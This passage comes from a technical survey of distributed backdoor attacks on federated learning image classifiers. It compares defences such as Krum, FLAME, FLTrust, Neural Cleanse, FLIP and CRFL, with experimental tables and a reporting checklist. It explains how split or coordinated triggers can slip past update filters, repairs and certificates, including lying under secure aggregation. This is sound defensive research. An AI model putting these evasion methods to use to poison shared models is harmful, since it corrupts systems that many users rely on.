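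One result in the MNIST weights supports the stealth claim. Four clients with the same target label took part in every round, and FoolsGold barely reduced their weights. Fung and colleagues report that FoolsGold mitigates backdoor attacks by groups of Sybils, so splitting the trigger may have helped DBA evade it. But the two papers used different networks and divided the data differently. Settling the question would require giving four MNIST clients the whole trigger and recording their FoolsGold weights.

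FoolsGold also requires the server to recognise returning clients. In a very large federation, most clients take part rarely or never, so the server has little history to compare.

### Distance to the nearest updates

Krum, a rule from 2017, favours updates with close neighbours. With n updates and f expected attackers, it scores each update by summing the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and the server keeps the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates instead. The server operator must choose f in advance, and Fung and colleagues put the theoretical limit of Multi-Krum at 33% malicious clients.

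Splitting the trigger could harm the attacker under Krum. Four clients with the whole trigger are likely to send similar updates, so each counts as a close neighbour of the others. Clients with only fragments send less similar updates. When several attackers are in the same round, this helps them against FoolsGold but hurts them against Krum.

Xie and colleagues used 12 clients per round and f = 4 in their image tests of Multi-Krum, so the server compared each update with its six nearest neighbours and kept eight of the 12. DBA did better than the single attacker on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-imagenet. Neither attack worked well on MNIST or the loan data. They suggest that honest clients quickly agree on the right direction in these easier tasks, so a malicious update stands out.

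The experiments also tested Bulyan, a stricter rule based on Krum, with 20 clients per round on image data and 15 on loan data. DBA had some success on CIFAR-10 but failed on the other three datasets. The single attacker failed completely on all four datasets under both rules.

The comparison favours DBA in two ways. Each DBA client had three accomplices as possible neighbours, whereas the single attacker had none. The server also discarded four updates per round in both cases, so it could remove the single attacker with any one of the four, but could remove the whole DBA group only if all four came from that group.

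### The main cluster and the trusted update

In FLAME, published in 2022, the server first compares the directions of all updates and keeps only the largest group of similar ones, which must contain more than half of the clients. It then shrinks any updates in this group longer than the median to the median length. After averaging, it adds random noise to cover remaining traces of a backdoor.

A small group of attackers gains nothing here by sending similar updates, because the server rejects a separate minority cluster as well as isolated updates. Splitting the trigger could help only if training on a fragment moved an attacker's update into the honest cluster.

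FLTrust, from 2021, gives the server a small clean dataset. In every round, the server trains the current model on this data to produce its own update, then compares each client's update with it. The server gives zero weight to updates that point away from its own and more weight to those that match its direction more closely. It also rescales the weighted updates to the length of its own.

FLTrust doesn't compare clients, so an update's score doesn't depend on how many attackers there are or how similar they are. Splitting the trigger can improve the score only if a fragment pulls the update less far from the clean direction than the whole trigger does. That is possible when the client trains briefly, but the wrong labels pull the update in the same direction whether the client uses a fragment or the whole trigger.

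### Equal attackers against the same defences

Lian and colleagues repeated their comparison of equal attackers, with random selection and the compact layout, under four defences: Multi-Krum, FLAME, FLTrust, and clipping with noise. The results below are percentages measured at the end of the attack on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, averaged over five seeds. "Admitted" is the share of malicious updates that the server included in its average.

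| Defence | Success, whole trigger | Success, fragments | Admitted, whole trigger | Admitted, fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 86.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Multi-Krum | 9.4 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| FLAME | 27.7 | 8.8 | 21.8 | 16.6 |
| FLTrust | 20.6 | 6.6 | 63.5 | 58.2 |
| Clipping with noise | 71.5 | 60.7 | 100 | 100 |

The three filters admitted split updates less often than whole-trigger updates, and the split attack did worse under every defence. Both results contradict the claim that splitting the trigger makes the attack stealthier.

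The differences in admission are too small, though, to explain the threefold gap in success by themselves. The attackers submit about 80 updates in 200 rounds. Under Multi-Krum, about four whole-trigger updates get through, and each trains the model on all four bars. Only about three split updates get through, so the model usually gets no training on at least one bar. Under FLAME, the model receives about 17 updates with the whole trigger but only about three for each separate bar. The split attack seems to fail mainly because the filter leaves too little training on each fragment, which is a version of the coverage problem.

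The results for attackers that each had two neighbouring bars fit this explanation. Each bar had two clients training on it instead of one. FLAME admitted 17.3% of these attackers' updates, hardly more than for single bars, but their success rate was twice as high, at 17.8%.

FLTrust admitted more than half of the malicious updates but still kept attack success low. An admitted update can have a very small weight, so admission alone is a poor measure of the attack's effect.

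### What gives the attackers away

Multi-Krum admitted few malicious updates. Lian and colleagues set it to keep eight of ten updates, so random selection would have admitted 80% of the malicious ones. Multi-Krum admitted 5.2% and 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and about 1% of either kind on MNIST.

On CIFAR-10, extra training may explain part of this, since malicious clients made six passes over their data and honest clients made two. On MNIST, however, both made two passes with the same learning rate, so the mislabelled images are probably what reveals the malicious clients. The attack starts from a model that already classifies digits well. An honest client has little to correct, while a malicious one trains on batches in which almost a third of the images have labels that contradict what the model has learned. Splitting the trigger leaves all of these wrong labels in place.

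Split updates did get past the filter slightly more often than whole-trigger updates in some tests on small networks. FLAME admitted 23.1% of split updates and 19.6% of whole-trigger updates on MNIST, and 21.9% and 19.1% on Fashion-MNIST. Under Multi-Krum and FLTrust, the rates differed by less than two percentage points, with split updates ahead in some tests and behind in others. This didn't help the attackers, because all three filters kept every version of the attack below 3% success on both datasets. These success rates are weak evidence about splitting, though, because the malicious clients made only two passes, and fragments often failed under those conditions even without a defence.

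Random selection makes malicious updates easier to filter than in the 2020 tests, because most are the only malicious update in their round. In those tests, Xie and colleagues placed four attackers among 12 clients in every round. The newer runs don't contradict their finding that DBA can get past Multi-Krum under those conditions, but they directly compare fragments with the whole trigger, which the older tests did not.

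Some networks contain batch normalisation, which stores running averages of internal signals alongside the trained weights. Lian and colleagues at first included these averages when their defences compared updates, and all the ResNet-18 runs with FLAME broke down after six to eight rounds. After they changed the code to exclude the averages and repeated the CIFAR-10 runs, the share of malicious updates that FLTrust admitted rose from about 26% to about 60%. Admission rates may therefore differ between papers because the servers compared different sets of numbers.

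Placing the fragments in the four corners gave the split trigger a clear advantage on CIFAR-10 when there was no defence. Lian and colleagues ran the four defences only on compact triggers, so it is unknown whether fragments in the corners get past these filters more easily.

### Clipping every update and adding noise

A server can also limit what every client contributes without deciding who is malicious. Lian and colleagues combined norm clipping with random noise on the parameters. They set the clipping limit to the median norm of honest updates over 300 rounds without an attack.

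Clipping stopped neither attack on CIFAR-10. The success rate fell from 87.0% to 71.5% for the whole trigger and from 86.4% to 60.7% for fragments. Clipping mainly weakens scaled updates, and these attackers don't scale theirs. After clipping, a malicious update is as long as a typical honest one and still points towards the backdoor.

More noise would interfere with the backdoor more but also damage the model. The chosen noise level, a standard deviation of 0.0005 per parameter, lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points in a trial run. Twice as much noise lowered it by 2.1 points, and ten times as much lowered it by 16.1.

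On Fashion-MNIST, the same kind of defence had a very different effect. The whole trigger still worked on 66.2% of images, but single bars worked on only 2.2% and pairs of neighbouring bars on 11.8%. Without a defence, the pairs had done as well as the whole trigger. So an attack that puts less of the trigger on each image can be equally strong without a defence but fail against a mild one. Longer local training might narrow the gap, since these runs also used two passes.

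The filters also affected clean accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 runs with the whole trigger, accuracy was 81.5% under FLAME, 84.5% under Multi-Krum, 86.5% under FLTrust and 86.6% with clipping and noise. Undefended models that Lian and colleagues retrained for a later test reached 85.7%. FLAME therefore lowered accuracy by about four points. FLTrust caused no visible loss, but it needed 100 clean images on the server.

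### Newer filters and coordinated updates

Later defences look for other irregularities in an update. FreqFed (2024) breaks the parameter changes down into frequencies and compares the low-frequency parts. AlignIns (2025) examines an update's overall direction and the signs of its most important parameters. BoBa (2025) first estimates what kind of data each client holds, so that it doesn't mistake an honest client with unusual data for an attacker. All three papers include DBA in their tests.

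These tests can show whether a filter stops DBA, but not whether splitting the trigger makes the attack harder to stop. According to Lian and colleagues, 20% of the clients ran DBA in the AlignIns experiments, but the paper doesn't say whether the server picked those clients at random. The FreqFed paper doesn't state the number of attackers. Neither paper includes a whole-trigger attack by the same number of clients.

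The attack called DBA also varies widely between papers. In tests of FedREDefense, another defence from 2024, 28 of 100 clients run DBA, all clients take part in every round, and the attackers multiply their updates by three. Larger updates may be easier to notice, but a larger group of attackers is harder to outvote, so a detection rate from these tests can't be assumed to hold for four randomly picked attackers who don't scale their updates.

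The low admission rates of 2026 come from runs in which the attackers only trained on marked data and sent the resulting updates. These rates don't apply to colluding attackers who jointly shape their updates to get past the filters.

### When the server sees only the sum

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that all these filters need. In the earlier single-parameter example, the server would see only the total change of 0.15, which ten clients each sending 0.015 would also produce. It could not measure individual distances, group clients, or compare their updates with a trusted one.

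Fung and colleagues state that FoolsGold assumes secure aggregation is off. Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust in their usual form assume this too. A federation that uses any of these defenses has to let the server see each client's update, which gives up some of the privacy federated learning is meant to provide.

RFA is a partial exception, because Pillutla and colleagues designed it to work with secure aggregation. Each client receives the current estimate of the geometric median and computes its own weight, which is smaller the farther its model is from that estimate. The clients then submit their weighted models through the secure protocol, which reveals only the combined result, so the server doesn't learn which clients sent distant updates. A few repetitions bring the estimate close to the geometric median and require about three times as much communication as ordinary averaging.

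This works only if malicious clients follow the protocol while the median is being computed. A client that has trained on poisoned data gets a low weight if it reports its distance truthfully, but it can claim a high weight by lying, and the server can't check. Pillutla and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover such behaviour and that no method built only from secure averages can. As a possible remedy, they suggest secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor that run code the device's owner can't alter.

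Research on split triggers usually assumes an attacker who controls everything its clients send, so the attacker could lie in this way. RFA under secure aggregation would then reliably protect only against an attacker who can change a client's training data or local training but not its aggregation software.

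## Searching and repairing the trained model

A backdoor that gets past the filters on updates ends up in the shared model. Anyone who holds the model can look for the backdoor without knowing its trigger, by searching for a small pattern that makes the model give the same answer for every image it is added to.

### Reconstructing a trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, uses a set of clean images to search for the smallest pattern that makes the model classify any of them as a chosen label, say "2". It repeats the search for every other label. In a clean MNIST model, all of these patterns should be fairly large, because turning any digit into a 2 takes many pixels. If one label needs far fewer pixels than the others, someone has probably planted a backdoor to it. To remove the backdoor, the owner adds the recovered pattern to clean images, keeps their correct labels, and trains the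 model on them until the pattern no longer changes its predictions.

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *FLIP*, describe the search as an optimisation. With the symbols slightly changed, the marked image is

x' = (1 − s) · x + s · δ

where x is the clean image and δ contains the colours of the pattern. The mask s has a value for each pixel, from 0 (unchanged) to 1 (fully replaced). The search adjusts s and δ to minimise

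L(f(x'), t) + λ‖s‖

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model f gives the marked image the target label t. The second is the sum of the mask values, which grows with the size of the pattern, and λ sets how much weight size gets.

This preference for small patterns could make the search miss parts of a split trigger. In the toy score with a margin of 10, one bar that adds 11 is enough, so the search would probably leave out the other three. The repair would then train the model to ignore that one bar, but the others might still work. The owner could search again, but only if they suspected that part of the trigger remained.

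If the network detects all four bars with a single filter for short white lines, unlearning one bar should weaken the others too. The backdoor may also be easier to find if individual bars can activate it. On CIFAR-10, a single bar has 6 pixels and the whole trigger has 24, so the target label would stand out more in a model that responds to one bar.

### Three repairs with 100 clean images

Lian and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They retrained models with four malicious clients that used either fragments of the trigger or the whole trigger, and repaired each model right after the attack. They tested ResNet-18 with compact and corner triggers and VGG-11 with compact ones, using five seeds for each combination, for 30 models. The server had 100 clean images for the repair.

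The simplest repair, fine-tuning, trains the model on the clean images for five more passes. Fine-pruning first removes the channels in the last convolutional stage that respond least to clean images, on the theory that a backdoor uses parts of the network that ordinary images do not activate. It stops removing channels once clean accuracy drops by more than one point, undoes the last removal, and fine-tunes the model in the same way. The third repair is Neural Cleanse.

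The table gives average attack success rates in percent. All columns are for the whole trigger except the last, which is for the best single fragment.

| Model and malicious training | Before | Fine-pruning | Fine-tuning | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse, best fragment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, compact, fragments | 86.4 | 85.9 | 86.4 | 11.7 | 4.2 |
| ResNet-18, compact, whole trigger | 87.0 | 85.6 | 86.0 | 20.9 | 1.3 |
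| ResNet-18, corners, fragments | 92.7 | 92.3 | 92.7 | 58.4 | 11.2 |
| ResNet-18, corners, whole trigger | 85.7 | 85.9 | 86.6 | 35.4 | 4.0 |
| VGG-11, compact, fragments | 75.4 | 80.2 | 80.4 | 19.0 | 23.3 |
| VGG-11, compact, whole trigger | 81.1 | 83.3 | 83.2 | 27.7 | 5.0 |

Fine-pruning and fine-tuning left the backdoors in place, and on VGG-11 strengthened them slightly. In the models trained on fragments, the best single bar still worked on 65% to 72% of images after either repair. Fine-tuning probably fails because the clean images don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the model's response to it. Many rounds of honest federated training do weaken a backdoor, but that is far more training than five passes over 100 images.

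Neural Cleanse worked better but lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points. Much of this loss seems to come from training on so few images, since fine-tuning alone lowered accuracy by 4.6 to 5.8 points without removing any of the backdoor. On ResNet-18, Neural Cleanse lost at most about two points more than fine-tuning did. A server with more clean data might therefore lose less accuracy in the repair. With 100 images, ResNet-18's error rate on clean images rises from about 14% to between 20% and 22%, which many operators would not accept.

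### What survives the repair

Lian and colleagues had defined the failure they were worried about as a whole-trigger success rate below 20% with at least one fragment still at 50% or more. No model met this definition. VGG-11 came closest, with the best fragment averaging 23.3% and the whole trigger 19.0% after Neural Cleanse. Testing only the whole trigger would have slightly underestimated how much of the backdoor remained.

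The opposite happened with corner fragments, where no single bar worked well any more but all four together still succeeded on 58.4% of images. The toy score can produce this result if the repair reduces each bar's contribution from 11 to 4. One bar then falls short of the margin of 10, but four bars add up to 16 and exceed it.

The corner backdoor planted with fragments also survived the repair much better than the one planted with the whole trigger, which fell to 35.4%. The fragment version was ahead in every seed, by 13.0 to 47.7 points, although it had led by only about seven points before the repair. In the compact layout, the fragments did worse than the whole trigger after the repair on both networks.

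Lian and colleagues do not establish why the corners make such a difference. Perhaps the network has a separate detector for each corner, and the search recovers a pattern that activates only some of them. The recovered patterns produced the target label on 99% of images in all 30 models, but they were not necessarily the patterns the attackers had planted. Measuring success rates for pairs and sets of three bars after the repair would help test this explanation. The corner test used one network and one configuration of Neural Cleanse, so other search settings might eliminate the difference.

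If a model is repaired during federated training, malicious clients that are still taking part can plant the backdoor again in later rounds. A single repair is therefore better suited to a model that has finished training.

### Honest clients that look for triggers

A federated server may have no clean images for the model's task. *Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes pruning and fine-tuning on the server as infeasible for this reason. The clients do have such images, and FLIP, Zhang and colleagues' defence, moves the search for triggers to them.

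In each round, every honest client reconstructs triggers from the model it has just received. The client adds these triggers to its own images, keeps the correct labels, and trains on these images together with clean ones. The server averages the updates as usual, so the honest clients keep weakening the backdoor while the malicious ones strengthen it. Once deployed, the model outputs no prediction if its confidence is below a threshold, typically 0.3 on MNIST and 0.4 on CIFAR-10.

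Searching for a trigger between every pair of classes would take too long, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of classes. So a client first runs one search per target label and uses the changes in the loss to estimate which classes are far apart. It then concentrates on those pairs and stores the distances for the next time the server selects it. If the client has more than five images of each class in a pair, it trains against triggers in both directions. Otherwise it trains only against triggers in the direction that starts from the class it has.

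The server doesn't need to look at individual updates, so FLIP should also work with secure aggregation, unlike most filters.

Zhang and colleagues tested it with four attackers among the ten clients in every round, starting after the model had converged. They also tried each half of the defence alone. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

| Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
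| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.7 |
| Confidence threshold only | 51.8 | 98.5 | 83.1 |
| Training against triggers only | 22.4 | 30.7 | 52.5 |
| Both | 1.9 | 17.7 | 22.9 |

After training alone, the backdoor still worked on more than half of the CIFAR-10 images. Much of the remaining improvement comes from withholding predictions, which stops the attacker from getting the target label but doesn't give the user the correct one. Clean accuracy fell by about two points on MNIST and by about seven on the other two datasets.

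The schedule is DBA's, but these figures may provide little evidence about trigger fragments. Zhang and colleagues don't explicitly state that each attacker used only part of the trigger, although they mention in an appendix that "each local trigger" is too small. Lian and colleagues list FLIP among the papers that don't run DBA.

FLIP also has a mathematical guarantee for a very simple case with a one-layer model, one honest client and one malicious client. The defence can't lower the loss on marked images compared with using no defence, provided that the reconstructed trigger is close enough to the real one at every pixel. This condition fits a split trigger badly, because a client that reconstructs only one of four white bars misses 12 white MNIST pixels completely, which makes the error at those pixels as large as possible. The defence may still help in that case, but the proof probably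 wouldn't cover it.

A direct test of FLIP against DBA comes from federations without a server. Liu and colleagues had each client run the defence and measured these success rates on the two methods of exchanging models:

| Attack | Swift | Swift with FLIP | DSGD | DSGD with FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBA | 65.6% | 43.1% | 71.2% | 67.9% |
| Whole trigger | 78.2% | 69.9% | 76.4% | 68.8% |
| Clustered fragments | 80.1% | 78.3% | 83.1% | 78.7% |

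FLIP was much less effective here than in its own paper. It lowered DBA's success rate by 22.5 points with Swift but by only 3.3 with DSGD, so it isn't clear whether FLIP removes fragments more or less easily than a whole trigger. It barely weakened the attack with clustered fragments.

The network's structure may explain some of this, since a single malicious client can have a lot of influence on a ring, where each client has only two neighbours. Liu and colleagues say they knew of no defence designed for such federations. They don't say whether they kept FLIP's confidence threshold, which accounted for much of its protection in the original tests.

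### Planting a test in the shared model

A server can also check each client's model by testing whether it retains a task the server planted. This check is useful because honest updates vary so much. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with very uneven data, Li and colleagues found that the one malicious client's updates were slightly smaller than those of most honest clients, and the filters tended to flag honest clients with large updates instead.

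*BackdoorIndicator* (Li and Dai, 2024) tests each client's returned model instead of comparing updates. Before sending out the shared model, the server trains it on randomly labeled images unrelated to the task. Honest training tends to erase the associations between these images and their labels, but a client that plants a backdoor for a certain label tends to preserve the server's associations for that label. When the models come back, the server measures how well each one retains the associations for each label and rejects a client whose score for any label is too high.

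Splitting the trigger shouldn't help the attacker much against this test, because every DBA client trains towards the same label whichever bar it uses. This is an inference from how the method works, and a weak fragment might preserve the server's associations less well than the whole trigger does. Li and Dai report that BackdoorIndicator consistently did better than the defences they compared it with. According to Lian and colleagues, their tests include DBA, with malicious clients making up 40% of the total and attacking in every round.

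The method can fail because a neural network has to assign one of its labels even to an image that fits none of them, and it often assigns the same one with high confidence. A client with many photographs of birds might return a model that labels most unfamiliar images "bird". That model would score highly on the server's images with that label, even if its training data contained no trigger. Li and colleagues found such high scores among honest clients even when the server had planted nothing.

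Their own method, Coward, reverses the test. The server plants its own backdoor, a watermark that makes the model assign a chosen label to unfamiliar images with a certain mark. It also gives the unmarked versions fixed labels so that the model's predictions for them vary less. Li and colleagues had found that planting a new and different backdoor strongly suppresses an earlier one. A malicious client therefore tends to erase the watermark, while an honest client tends to keep it, so the server rejects models that have lost it.

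With this reversal, a high score counts in the client's favour, so a model's overconfidence about unfamiliar images is less likely to get an honest client falsely accused. Li and colleagues report better detection and fewer false accusations than with earlier methods.

The two methods seem to rely on opposite effects, since a second backdoor preserves the first in one method and erases it in the other. The labels may explain the difference, because backdoors with different labels also destroyed each other in the DMBA tests without replay. If so, Coward might work less well when the server happens to choose the attacker's target label for its watermark.

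Coward may be less effective against split triggers. A client erases the watermark only if it changes the model enough, and training on a four-pixel bar may change it less than training on the whole trigger. An experiment could test this by giving the same malicious clients fragments in one run and the whole trigger in another, then comparing how much of the watermark survives.

Both methods require the server to examine each returned model separately, so neither works with ordinary secure aggregation.

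### What a certificate can promise

A defence that stops current attacks may fail against one designed to get around it. Certified defences instead come with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a prediction, so their usefulness depends on those limits as well as on the proof.

CRFL, which Xie, Chen and colleagues proposed in 2021, clips the shared model's parameters after each round and adds random noise. To classify an input, it makes many noisy copies of the final model and takes a majority vote. It then provides a certificate for that input, which guarantees that the vote would have been the same if the attackers had trained on clean data, as long as the backdoor's magnitude stays within a limit. The limit shrinks as the number of attackers or the amount of marked data grows.

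An example with one parameter shows why noise makes such a proof possible. Suppose the model answers "7" when the parameter is below 1.0 and "2" otherwise, and honest training gives 0.5. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so about 84% of the noisy copies vote for "7". If attackers push the parameter up to 0.8, about 66% still do. The majority changes only if they push it past 1.0, so an attack that moves the parameter by less than 0.5 doesn't change the majority answer.

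If each attacker in this example could move the parameter by at most 0.1, four attackers would be safe to ignore but six would not, whether or not they had split the trigger. The real proof is harder because a model has millions of parameters and later rounds of training change the effect of the attack.

CRFL's guarantee doesn't apply to every DBA attack. Zhang and colleagues note that such certificates cover only backdoors of limited magnitude, and the staged schedule multiplies each malicious update by 100. Lian and colleagues report that the CRFL paper tests coordinated model replacement but not DBA. More noise would strengthen the guarantee but also damage the model, as Lian and colleagues found in their own tests with clipping and noise.

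Yang and colleagues published a certified defence for graphs together with their Opt-GDBA attack. The defence leaves training unchanged and divides the graph to be classified into several smaller graphs, has the model classify each one, and takes a majority vote. A trigger can change only the votes of the smaller graphs it touches.

Suppose 11 of 15 parts vote "toxic" and four vote "harmless". A trigger that reaches three parts can flip at most three votes, which leaves "toxic" ahead by eight to seven. A trigger that reaches four could change the outcome. The defender can therefore work out, for each graph, how large a trigger would have to be to change the outcome.

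This argument holds for any trigger shape or position, even if single fragments can activate the backdoor on their own. A model with a backdoor still makes its usual prediction for every part that contains no piece of the trigger. The drawback is that the model has to classify inputs, such as molecules, from incomplete pieces. Yang and colleagues report that the accuracy they could guarantee was close to normal accuracy in some cases and moderately lower in others, and that the defence stopped their own attack.

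### Fifteen papers that test against DBA

Lian and colleagues audited 15 benchmark papers, 11 on defences and four on attacks. All 15 test only the whole trigger, so none shows whether single fragments still work after a defence is applied.

Many papers also omit details of the attack setup. Four don't give the number of DBA clients, and eight don't report whether the experimenter assigned those clients to training rounds or the server drew them at random. Only one reports whether the attackers scaled their updates.

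These omissions make results hard to interpret. In the standard setting, forced attackers send ten times as many updates as randomly selected ones. IBA, one of the attack papers, has four DBA clients attack together every tenth round. This produces the same average number of malicious updates per round as random selection in the standard setting, but all four fragments arrive at once, which changes the problem for a filter that compares updates with each other.

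### What a defence paper should report

Lian and colleagues end with a checklist for such experiments, in which they mainly ask defence papers to test the fragments. Testing all 15 combinations of the four bars requires more test images but no further training. A paper could report the success rate of the whole trigger and the highest rate among the other 14 patterns, both with and without the defence. In the repair test, measuring only the whole trigger would have missed the stronger fragments on VGG-11, and measuring only single fragments would have missed the 58.4% that survived in the corner layout.

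Tests also need to vary the trigger's layout. On the same network, Neural Cleanse left attack success at 11.7% with DBA's compact bars and 58.4% with the pieces in the corners, so a defence tested only on the compact bars could look better than it is. Papers need to report how long the attackers trained locally, because otherwise a reader might credit the defence with stopping an attack that had too little training to work.

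A paper that claims a defence copes well or badly with split triggers in particular must also test the same malicious clients with the whole trigger. It must report how many malicious updates arrived in each round, whether the attackers scaled them, and how many the defence let through. The FLTrust results showed that the number let through isn't enough by itself.

Papers should report clean accuracy next to every attack success rate. For defences that can abstain, such as FLIP, they should also report how often the model abstains on clean images, because a model that abstains on most inputs would appear very secure.

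Papers should also report the results of individual runs, since an average can hide that a split trigger worked in some runs and failed in others. Federated training continues after a defence has acted, so the tests should include later rounds, both with and without the attackers taking part.
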